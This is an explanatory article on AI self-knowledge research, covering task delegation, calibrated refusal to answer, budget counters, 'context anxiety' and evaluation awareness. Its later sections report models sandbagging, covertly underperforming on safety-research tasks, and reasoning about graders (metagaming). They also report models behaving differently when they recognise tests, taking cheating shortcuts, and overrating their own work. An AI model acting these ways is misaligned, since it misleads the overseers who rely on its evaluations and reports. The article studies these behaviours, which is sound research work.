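Yang and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had merely learned which questions are hard for everyone. They asked models trained on mathematics or science to judge 722 programming problems. An unrelated model, OLMoE, attempted each problem 32 times to provide a separate measure of difficulty. A model's choices about what to delegate still correlated with its own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant (0.22 to 0.32), but hardly correlated with OLMoE's when its own was held constant (0.04 to 0.09). A rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE found hardest, scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the models' own choices.

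This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the contract game, but a single outside model is an imperfect measure of general difficulty. The average result of ten models might predict the choices better, and earlier research found that other models' results predicted exam accuracy very well. Comparison with a nearly identical model would be an even harder test, for the reason Song and colleagues gave about introspection.

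The judgements were also useful in training. The researchers selected medical questions that a model would probably delegate, left out the most extreme cases, and trained the model on the rest. Qwen3-4B reached 56–57% accuracy on a medical test, compared with 48% after training on the full set of questions and 42% with no medical training. In this case, a better choice of training questions made the model more capable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage over training on the full set was at most one percentage point.

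### Learning to say "I don't know"

Declining is also an option in ordinary question answering, where a chatbot can admit that it doesn't know. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether they knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of each model, scored them on both kinds of question, and moved the model's weights towards the better copies. The scoring worked like this:

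| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

If the researchers had rewarded only accurate self-reports, a model could have earned full marks by getting everything wrong and saying it knew nothing.

After this training, the AUROC of three Qwen2.5 models reached about 0.75, up from 0.60 for the middle-sized one. The improvement also appeared when the researchers asked the questions in a new way that allowed the models to reply "I don't know". The researchers also taught one model a set of invented facts and then trained it on ordinary trivia. It became better at recognising which of the invented facts it had learned. A general sense that famous subjects are easy would not have helped it with invented facts.

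Four of the five models also became more accurate, by between 2 and 16 percentage points, but the scoring rewarded correct answers too, so this gain may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, provides a cleaner test because its accuracy hardly changed, from 42.9% to 41.9%. Suppose it answers only when it says it knows, winning a dollar for each correct answer and losing a dollar for each wrong one. From Park and colleagues' figures, we can calculate that it would lose about $4 per hundred questions before training and make about $11 afterwards. With perfect self-knowledge, it would make about $42.

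The same calculation gives a different result for a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had none of this training, answered 93.2% of the questions correctly but reported knowing the answer to only 82.2%. It would have been right about most of the others. If each right answer earned a dollar and each wrong answer lost one, it would make $86 per hundred questions by answering everything and $75 by answering only when it claimed to know. Following its self-reports would make more money only if a wrong answer lost more than about four and a half times what a right answer earned, which may be the case for medical advice.

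### Rewarding an agent for predicting its own failure

An agent's task takes many steps, so it is less obvious how to train its confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence at every step and compared each statement with how the whole attempt turned out. The basic reward was

r = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This formula makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of success is 30%, an agent that says 30% can expect a reward of 0.79, while one that says 90% can expect only 0.43.

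The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, performed household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. It succeeded in about 20% of attempts both before and after training, so the test held skill nearly fixed. Across four versions of the reward, the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent's confidence also came much closer to its success rate, but Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

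The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. The practical benefit was also narrower than the AUROC suggests. If the untrained agent had attempted only the half of the tasks in which it had the most early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them, compared with 35% to 36% for the trained versions. Training did help the agent predict failure earlier. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. An agent that can tell sooner that a task is beyond it can stop after fewer steps.

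In a second simulation, TextWorld, the trained agent did become better at telling apart attempts at the same task in their early steps. Its success rate also rose from 15% to 26%, but the training rewarded success as well as accurate confidence, so we can't tell whether self-knowledge led to the extra successes.

### Asking for help only when it is needed

An agent doesn't have to choose between doing a whole task and giving it up. It can ask for help with the steps it finds difficult. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, trained agents to do this, using records of successful work. At each step, they compared the untrained agent's choice with the recorded action:

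- If the agent chose the recorded action immediately, the training example told it simply to act.
- If it chose wrongly but corrected itself when asked to think again, the example told it to stop and reflect.
- If it was still wrong, the example told it to consult a collection of written advice about such tasks.

The trained agent then decided which of these to do at each step. In ALFWorld, an agent built on Llama-8B succeeded 84% of the time while consulting the advice for 15% of its actions. Comparable trained agents succeeded 78% of the time without advice, and 75% and 78% of the time when they received it at every step. A smaller agent, built on Gemma-2B, consulted the advice for 26% of its actions and succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% for the other agents. The results on a simulated shopping site were similar, but the gains were smaller.

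Advice that an agent doesn't need may distract it, which would explain why more advice was not better. But the researchers also trained the rival agents differently, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments. The labels are imperfect because a household task can have several sensible next actions, and the method counts a sensible action as a mistake if it wasn't the one recorded. Still, the weaker agent asked for help more often, which is encouraging because an agent with some sense of its own limits should do so.

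### Does a separate evaluator make self-assessment unnecessary?

If agents are poor judges of themselves, developers could have something else judge them. Anthropic describes an engineer's attempts to have Claude build websites and full applications without human help. When asked to assess their own work, the agents tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good.

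The engineer therefore had one agent build and another evaluate. The evaluator was also a language model, and it too was lenient. In early runs, it found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. This fuller harness produced the $200 computer game, which worked when the $9 version did not. In a later project, a music program, the evaluator noticed that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. These are single projects with several changes made at once, so they don't show how much the evaluator contributed.

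Using a different model as the judge does not by itself ensure good judgments. In a small test of 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's repairs. GPT was less generous to Gemini's repairs than to its own, but Gemini was more generous to GPT's than to its own, and all the judges were overconfident. Whether the evaluator gets new information probably matters more. Kaddour's reviewers could only read the code, whereas Anthropic's evaluator opened the finished program and clicked through it as a user would. It didn't need to know anything about the builder's abilities to discover that a button did nothing.

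Once work is finished, a good test can replace much of an agent's self-assessment. But it comes too late to save the effort of an attempt the agent should never have started, and some failures, such as an email to the wrong client, happen before anyone can inspect them. Before the work begins, the model itself may predict its success better than an outside judge. Yang and colleagues trained separate predictors to estimate whether a model could solve a question, leaving the model unchanged. In mathematics, these predictors had macro F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.73, compared with 0.84 to 0.85 for models trained to judge themselves.

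An evaluator also costs money, and Anthropic found that it was worth paying for only on tasks the builder couldn't do reliably by itself. That included much of the work with Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 could do more unaided, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on many tasks. If a developer lets the agent decide which tasks need checking, the developer is again relying on the agent's self-assessment.

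## Does an agent work better when it knows what resources it has left?

A harness can show an agent exactly how many tool calls, tokens or minutes it has left. To decide whether to start a long task, the agent also needs to know how many the task will take, which a counter can't show.

### Search agents with a visible budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a counter helps agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent had separate limits on searches and page visits, and the harness stopped it when it reached either one.

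An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same number of searches whatever its limit, averaging 13.8 with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It usually stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent searched more when the limit was higher, averaging 22.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 29.9 with a limit of 100. It reached the limit of 30 on 43% of the questions.

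The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which inserts a line after each tool result giving the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. They tested it with a limit of 100 of each on three sets of questions: BrowseComp, which requires persistent searching, a similar set in Chinese, and exam questions that can't be answered by reasoning alone. The table gives accuracy without and with the tracker:

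| Model | BrowseComp | Chinese set | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

The gains are small, from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and in six of the nine comparisons the margins of error overlap. But all nine comparisons favour the tracker, so the effect is probably real. If the tracker made no difference, that would happen only about once in 500 times.

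The tracker looked more useful when the limit was tight. With a limit of 10 searches and 10 page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker scored 12.8% on BrowseComp and cost 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker, it needed a limit of 100 to score 12.6%, and cost 9.9 cents. The tracker therefore gave about the same accuracy for 31% less money.

The saving disappeared when both agents had a limit of 10. The agent without the tracker scored 10.3% and spent 5.2 cents, while the agent with the tracker scored higher but spent 31% more and opened nearly twice as many pages. The extra work may explain part of its advantage, but probably not all of it, since the agent without the tracker scored only 10.5% when it had a limit of 30 and spent 8.0 cents.

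### Limits that the agent reaches

An agent that stops after 14 searches has little reason to care whether its limit is 30 or 100. In software repair, where agents do run out of tool calls, Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave 500 repairs to an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash, with these results:

| Limit on tool calls | Repairs completed without the tracker | Repairs completed with the tracker |
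|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a limit of 50, both versions used about 46 calls per repair and cost about 19 cents, so extra spending doesn't explain the 18.6-point gain. A likely explanation is that the harness stopped the agent without the tracker while it was still investigating or testing, before it had handed in a repair. Ten more calls raised that agent's success rate by 16 points, which suggests that many of its attempts were nearly finished. The tracker's advantage also shrank to 7 points at a limit of 70, as we would expect if it mainly helped the agent finish on time. The tracker improved the agent's decisions about how to use its calls, rather than its ability to repair software.

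The researchers also tested the tracker in simulated conversations with a shop's customers. With a limit of 10 tool calls, it raised the success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the agent used fewer calls. Without the tracker, the success rate was 59.0% at limits of both 30 and 50, so neither limit seems to have constrained the agent. Yet the tracker added 2.4 points at a limit of 30 and 4.2 at 50. Those gains could be due to chance, since there were only 114 tasks. If they are real, the tracker must have helped in some way other than warning the agent about the limit.

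### Is it the count or the advice?

The Budget Tracker comes with advice. Its prompt divides the budget into bands and recommends a way of working in each:

- With at least 70% left, make three to five varied searches at once and open up to two or three promising pages.
- With 30% to 70% left, make two or three more precise searches and open one or two pages.
- With 10% to 30% left, make one focused search and open at most one page.
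- With less than 10% left, use a tool only if it is essential.

An agent that makes 14 of a possible 100 searches never leaves the top band, so in effect it has the same instruction throughout, to search broadly and read a few pages. A developer could give it that instruction without a counter. The agent with the tracker may have made more than 14 searches, but it would need more than 30 to reach the second band.

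Liu and colleagues did not test the advice and the count separately, so their web search results don't show that knowing the budget helped. The count probably mattered more in software repair, where the agent used most of its calls and would have passed through several bands, but that prompt also included similar advice.

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran an experiment that separates information from the effect of adding words to a prompt. They gave short programs with bugs to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, and in some conditions stopped it at about 1,500 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts. Some prompts stated the budget. Others contained a placebo, a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. There were 544 runs in each condition:

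| Did the harness enforce the limit? | Sentence added to the prompt | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | The budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | The placebo | 60.7% |
| Yes | The budget | 57.9% |

The success rate rose by 4.4 points when the agent was told its budget, but by 7.2 points when it was given the placebo. Without the placebo, the researchers would have concluded that stating the budget helped. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget changed the success rate by −2.8 points (margin of error −6.2 to +0.7), or by −4.2 points with a tighter limit. A countdown at every turn did no better than an irrelevant line at every turn (58.0% against 58.7%), and telling the agent to plan its work and stay within the budget didn't help either.

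It is unclear why the placebo worked. Nabi and colleagues think that almost any additional sentence might have changed the model's behaviour, but they tried only one, and it mentioned evaluations. They propose repeating the experiment with a range of unrelated sentences.

These agents also had few decisions to make. At each turn, the agent wrote a complete corrected program and learned how many hidden tests it passed. It had no tools to choose between and no long investigation to cut short, so there was little it could do differently with two attempts left than with one. Models also find it hard to keep track of tokens but can easily count tool calls, so Nabi and colleagues suggest that stating a limit on calls might be more useful. Their result is good evidence that mentioning a budget doesn't help by itself, but weaker evidence about an agent with 50 tool calls to divide between investigating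 a fault, fixing it and testing the fix.

A direct test would give the software-repair agent the same advice with a true count, a false count, or no count. If the agent did no better with the true count than in the other two cases, the advice would explain the gain.

### A fuller system built around the budget

Liu and colleagues also built a larger harness, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), that uses the remaining budget in planning and checking. It works like this:

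1. The agent sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can suggest possible answers, and narrow ones, which can confirm an answer.
2. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, records what each one cost, and revises the list as the budget falls.
3. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks the answer against every clue. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the system accepts the answer, continues the same line of research or abandons it.
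4. After accepting an answer or abandoning a line of research, the system writes a summary and makes a new attempt with whatever budget remains.
5. When either budget runs out, a language model chooses among the accepted answers.

Without additional training, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6% on BrowseComp, from 31.5% to 46.0% on the Chinese questions, and from 20.5% to 27.0% on the exam questions.

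Most of this improvement came from planning, checking and trying again. On BrowseComp, the tracker alone raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Planning and checking raised it to 18.7%, with the system stopping at the first answer it accepted. Using the remaining budget for further attempts added the last 5.9 points. The full system averaged 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches and 10 cents for the ordinary agent.

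A fairer comparison is to run the ordinary agent repeatedly until it uses up the same budget, then take its most common answer. BATS beat this method at every budget tested on 200 BrowseComp questions. On the Chinese set, a version of BATS that stopped at the first accepted answer exceeded 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while repeated runs of the ordinary agent cost more than 50 cents for a similar result. BATS is therefore an efficient way to organise a search, but these comparisons don't show how much the budget information contributes. Measuring that would require hiding the remaining budget from the agent while keeping the planning and checking in place.

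### Anthropic's counters for Claude

Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation describes one of the two kinds of counter the company has offered developers. The feature, called context awareness, gives a model a running count of the space left in its context window. A line at the start of the conversation states the total, 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, another line gives an update, for example that the model has used 35,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Developers don't have to switch this on. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive the count, and many newer models have windows of a million tokens.

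Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains a different feature, which several newer models support. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to a request, including its reasoning, tool calls, the results it reads and its final answer. The model sees a countdown as it works. If the budget is 100,000 tokens and the model writes 5,000 tokens, reads 2,800 tokens of results and writes another 4,000, the countdown falls to 88,200. The budget is only advisory, so a developer who needs a firm limit must set one separately.

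Even an automatic countdown can be wrong. A developer's own software may shorten a long conversation by replacing its earlier parts with a summary. Anthropic's service then has no record of the tokens the model used on those parts, and the countdown resets to the full budget unless the developer supplies the correct figure.

Neither guide reports a measured effect on the quality of the model's work. Anthropic recommends that developers first record how many tokens their tasks normally use, then start with a budget that would cover about 99% of those tasks and adjust it after testing.

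### Context anxiety

The best-known case against giving a model this kind of knowledge comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently as it approached the end of its context window. Some of the changes were useful. The model summarised its progress and became more decisive about finishing repairs, and it ran more commands in parallel while it still had plenty of space.

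But it also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even if there was plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name need not imply any feelings.

The engineers first tried to prevent the shortcuts with instructions. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so they added another at the end. They got better results by switching on a version of the model with a million-token context window but allowing it to use only 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of space, and the shortcuts stopped.

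This is close to the test of altering an agent's counter and watching whether its behaviour changes, because the real limit stayed at 200,000 tokens and only the apparent limit changed. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have been using information about its own resources. But Cognition gives no figures for how often the problem occurred or how much the change helped, so this is one engineering team's experience rather than a controlled experiment.

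Cognition doesn't explain why the model would underestimate its remaining space if Anthropic's service was giving it an exact count. The model may have guessed between updates, or confused the space it had left with its estimate of the space the work would need.

As another consequence, the model wrote many notes for itself, especially when the window was short or nearly full. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of Devin's own memory system, performance fell because the notes left out details the model later needed.

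Anthropic's engineers had the same problem when they used Sonnet 4.5 to build software over several hours. They usually handle a full context window with compaction, in which the harness summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent carries on. Compaction didn't solve the problem with Sonnet 4.5, so they had to use context resets, in which the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written account of the work so far and the next steps. Resets made the harness slower and more complicated, and the new agent depended on the quality of the handover.

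Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had gone and the resets had become "dead weight". The engineers removed the resets and went back to compaction in one continuous session. In a later project with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for more than two hours.

One explanation is that the newer models judge their resources better. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 do not receive an automatic count of their remaining context, so they may also have had less to react to. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by giving Opus 4.5 the same count that Sonnet 4.5 received.

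### Knowing what is left and knowing what is needed

A model can also give up too early because it overestimates the work ahead. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work, and 12 disks take 4,095 moves. All the puzzles in the test fitted within the models' limits.

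The researchers had other language models read each attempt at the puzzle and look for statements that the task was too long to finish. Such statements appeared in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that made this behaviour well known. Models without Anthropic's counter can therefore show it too.

Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens their solutions needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. After the researchers allowed for the model and the number of disks, attempts that expressed worry were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. When they did succeed, they were 54% longer.

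This doesn't prove that overestimating caused the failures. The researchers asked for the estimate after the attempt, and a model that was already struggling might have been more likely to complain about the task's length. Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. Its success rate on five-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, rose from 77% to 83%, while training on all correct solutions lowered it to 47%. With only 30 puzzles of each size, the rise amounts to two more puzzles solved. The training made the model more persistent but didn't necessarily make its estimates more accurate.

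Agents at work more often make the opposite mistake. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models doing four kinds of task, including software repair and managing a warehouse. They replayed each attempt up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to spend. The model could give a range or say that the task had become impossible. Asking during a replay kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the work.

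All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on every kind of task. On successful software repairs, the true cost fell within the model's predicted range between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting whether they would finish, with a correlation of about 0.35.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and tended to warn of failure only in the last fifth. This optimism resembles agents' tendency to overrate their finished work.

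Even so, the warnings had some value. Stopping whenever the model labelled a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but it also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of an agent's jobs failed and each failed attempt cost $1, the rule would save $14 to $32 per hundred jobs and lose about two to four successes. The break-even value of a successful job would then be somewhere between $3 and $20, and the rule would be worth using only for jobs worth less than that. It would not make sense for a repair that would take an engineer a day, though it might for a cheap web search.

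A harness can make some of these estimates with simple arithmetic. If an agent has spent $300 in the first three of 12 turns, it will spend another $900 if it continues at the same rate. Lin and colleagues compared the models with this method on the warehouse task. The models were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would use but had no consistent advantage in predicting how much money they would spend. Self-knowledge is most useful when the rest of a job will differ from the part already done.

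Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5% to about 90% when it judged whether it would finish. Its ranges for the remaining cost improved less, and even after further training they contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

The evidence on time limits is similar. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can control how long they work, notes that they keep failing even with timestamps. But in *Timely Machine* (2026), a model trained to check a timer finished more tasks on time than Qwen3-8B when the time limit was cut by a quarter. That model had both a timer and practice using it, so the timer alone may not explain the result.

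### When is a wrong belief worse than none?

False beliefs about identity can also disrupt ordinary work. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. At one point, the model began to behave as though it were a person, even though its instructions described it as a digital agent. It promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal only after inventing a story that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke.

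The cost of a wrong belief about resources is easier to calculate. Suppose finishing a job is worth $100, stopping early with a partial result is worth $40, and running out of tokens halfway is worth nothing. Suppose also that the agent has enough tokens to finish 80% of its jobs.

Without a counter, the agent always tries to finish and earns $80 per job on average. If it knows exactly what it has left and what each job needs, it stops early on the other 20% and earns $88. Now suppose it underestimates its remaining tokens, and therefore also stops early on a fraction q of the jobs it could have finished. Its average earnings are

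88 − 48q dollars.

If q is one half, the agent earns $64 with the counter, $16 less than without it. The counter lowers the agent's earnings whenever q is above one sixth.

Overestimating is safer in this example. An agent that always believes it has plenty left behaves like one with no counter and still earns $80. This may be why Cognition's trick worked, even though it made the model's belief about its limit less accurate. Devin also had its own system for summarising long conversations, so the model itself didn't need to prepare for the end of the window.

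The result changes when resources are scarce. If the agent has enough tokens for only 20% of its jobs, it earns an average of $20 without a counter and $52 with perfect knowledge of what it has left. Even an agent so pessimistic that it always stops early earns $40. The software repairs with a limit of 50 tool calls were closer to this case, since many attempts reached the limit before they were finished. Devin was closer to the earlier case, where resources were less scarce, since the model often had plenty of space left when it began to take shortcuts.

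## How much of a higher test score comes from recognising the test?

An agent that misjudges its remaining tokens does worse work, and a customer can see the result. When a model recognises a test, its score can change even if its work for customers stays the same. This can happen in three ways:

- Trying harder. The model reasons for longer or checks its answers more carefully than it would in ordinary use.
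- Holding back. The model deliberately gives worse answers than it could, perhaps because it has read that a high score will lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging.
- Bypassing the task. The model finds a route to the score that skips the work, such as a published copy of the answers.

These effects can offset one another. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems in ordinary use. In a test, it solves 6 more by taking extra care, deliberately fails 10 of the original 60, and finds leaked answers to 8 others that it couldn't have solved. It scores 64, only 4 points higher than in ordinary use, but 24 of the 100 results have changed.

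A model can also do any of these things without recognising a test. For example, it may come across leaked answers during an ordinary web search. To measure how much recognition contributes to the score, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the problems the same.

### Does a model do better work when it thinks it is in a test?

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with two styles of prompt. One resembled an exam, with formal headings, a cautious tone and a request to show working. The other resembled a business request and asked for only the answer. The tasks included mathematics, code repair and supplying citations.

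The exam prompts made the model's reasoning longer, by hundreds of characters in some tasks and more than a thousand in others, but the gains in accuracy were small or inconsistent. In code repair, more answers had the required layout but no more contained a correct fix, so giving marks for layout would have raised the score without any improvement in the fixes. When the exam headings were in Urdu, accuracy sometimes fell.

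The exam prompts hinted at a test, but they also included a request to show working, which would lengthen an answer whoever was asking. That request should have favoured the exam prompts, so it can't explain why they helped so little.

The placebo in Nabi and colleagues' budget experiment mentioned automated evaluations, so it accidentally tested the same idea. The model repaired more programs with the placebo, perhaps because the mention of evaluations made it try harder, but an irrelevant sentence about the weather might have helped just as much.

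A study of harmful requests illustrates the difficulty. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured how often 35 open models complied with such requests under different framings:

| Framing of the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The claim that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more than the framing in the second row did. If a belief in testing had caused the drop in the second row, we would expect that claim to raise compliance. Both framings may simply have made the answer seem important.

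One way around this problem is to alter the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. Nayan and colleagues did this with small Gemma models, after finding a signal in them that separated tests from ordinary use. Altering the signal changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while random alterations did not. This part of the study was also about safety behaviour, but the same method could show whether believing it is being tested improves a model's mathematics.

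Skill at spotting tests is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. In one study, the best of 37 open models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this skill came from recognising the format of test questions. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models did no better than chance. Across the study's measures of awareness, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, does not measure the tendency to act on it, because methods for doing so are still immature.

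### What the model thinks the test is for

A student who knows they are taking an exam but misunderstands what it covers may do worse than one who treats it as ordinary homework. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found something similar when they compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in safety tests and in comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent comes across a warning or restriction during a long task.

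All six models did worse in a test of respecting warnings than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. When they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which could give them a reason to ignore a genuine warning as a planted trick.

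These figures alone don't show that the mistaken belief caused the failures, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it substantially.

This is the clearest evidence here that awareness of a test can matter less than beliefs about how to pass it. But success meant making a safe decision rather than solving a hard problem, and the real cases only approximately matched the test cases.

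In a smaller experiment in November 2026, peralice placed two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%.

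If a grader had accepted the shortcut as a success, awareness of the test would have lowered Fable 5.2's score. The line also revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the benchmark's objective rather than to being tested. The author describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

Developers have begun to treat this as a general problem with fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses whether evaluation awareness limits how well test results apply outside the test. According to Infobae, the company wrote that each generation of its models detects tests more easily, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI is concerned that it could overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

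In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge concluded that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages don't measure how large the resulting error is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

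### Reasoning about the grader during training

During training, a model can develop beliefs about how to pass tests, even if nobody teaches it those beliefs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits a program. The reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is wrong, or if the model hasn't reached a conclusion about whether it is in training, a test or real use.

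The researchers examined a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any training for safety. Their post, which OpenAI published, reports two measures that changed differently:

| Reasoning in the model's written thoughts | In alignment tests | In capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test of alignment | Rose from 2% to 20.6% | Stayed at zero |
| Metagaming of any kind | Rose | Rose |

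This stretch of training included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The capability tests were hard engineering tasks. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar rise in metagaming.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase in metagaming. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also began to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

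This looks like the pressure Cotra predicted, since the model was learning to think about what earns reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that such reasoning is broadly useful for earning a high reward. But they measured how often the model reasoned this way, not whether the reasoning made it better at engineering. Even if its engineering scores rose at the same time, that would be weak evidence that the reasoning helped, because the training was meant to raise those scores. Cheating doesn't seem to have been the main source of reward, since successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period.

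A developer could start by comparing attempts at the same problem, from the same stage of training, with and without metagaming. This comparison could mislead, because a model may be more likely to think about the grader when it is stuck. A more convincing test would be to suppress reasoning about the grader in half of the attempts and see whether accuracy falls.

### Holding back

In one test from the same study, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level would block its release. In a second version, scoring below that level would block it. The model's reasoning about evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version. Both versions mentioned the evaluation, so the difference came from whether a high or a low score would block release.

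Misaligned actions in the first version rose from 1.7% of attempts at the end of this stretch of training to 10.8% at release. If every misaligned action at release was a deliberate failure on a question the model could have answered, holding back would have lowered its score by about 11 points. That is an upper limit for a rather artificial case, since most capability tests include no warning of a penalty for doing well.

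A later case shows that a model can underperform without any such announcement. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's results from closely matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the task looked like capabilities research, but about 10% when it looked like safety research. A developer who gave only the safety version would have underestimated the model's performance by more than a third.

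The researchers varied what the work appeared to be for, not whether it looked like a test, so their result isn't evidence that recognising a test makes a model hold back. One of them, Marcus Williams, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. His simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, so we shouldn't assume that a more cautious model always does better work.

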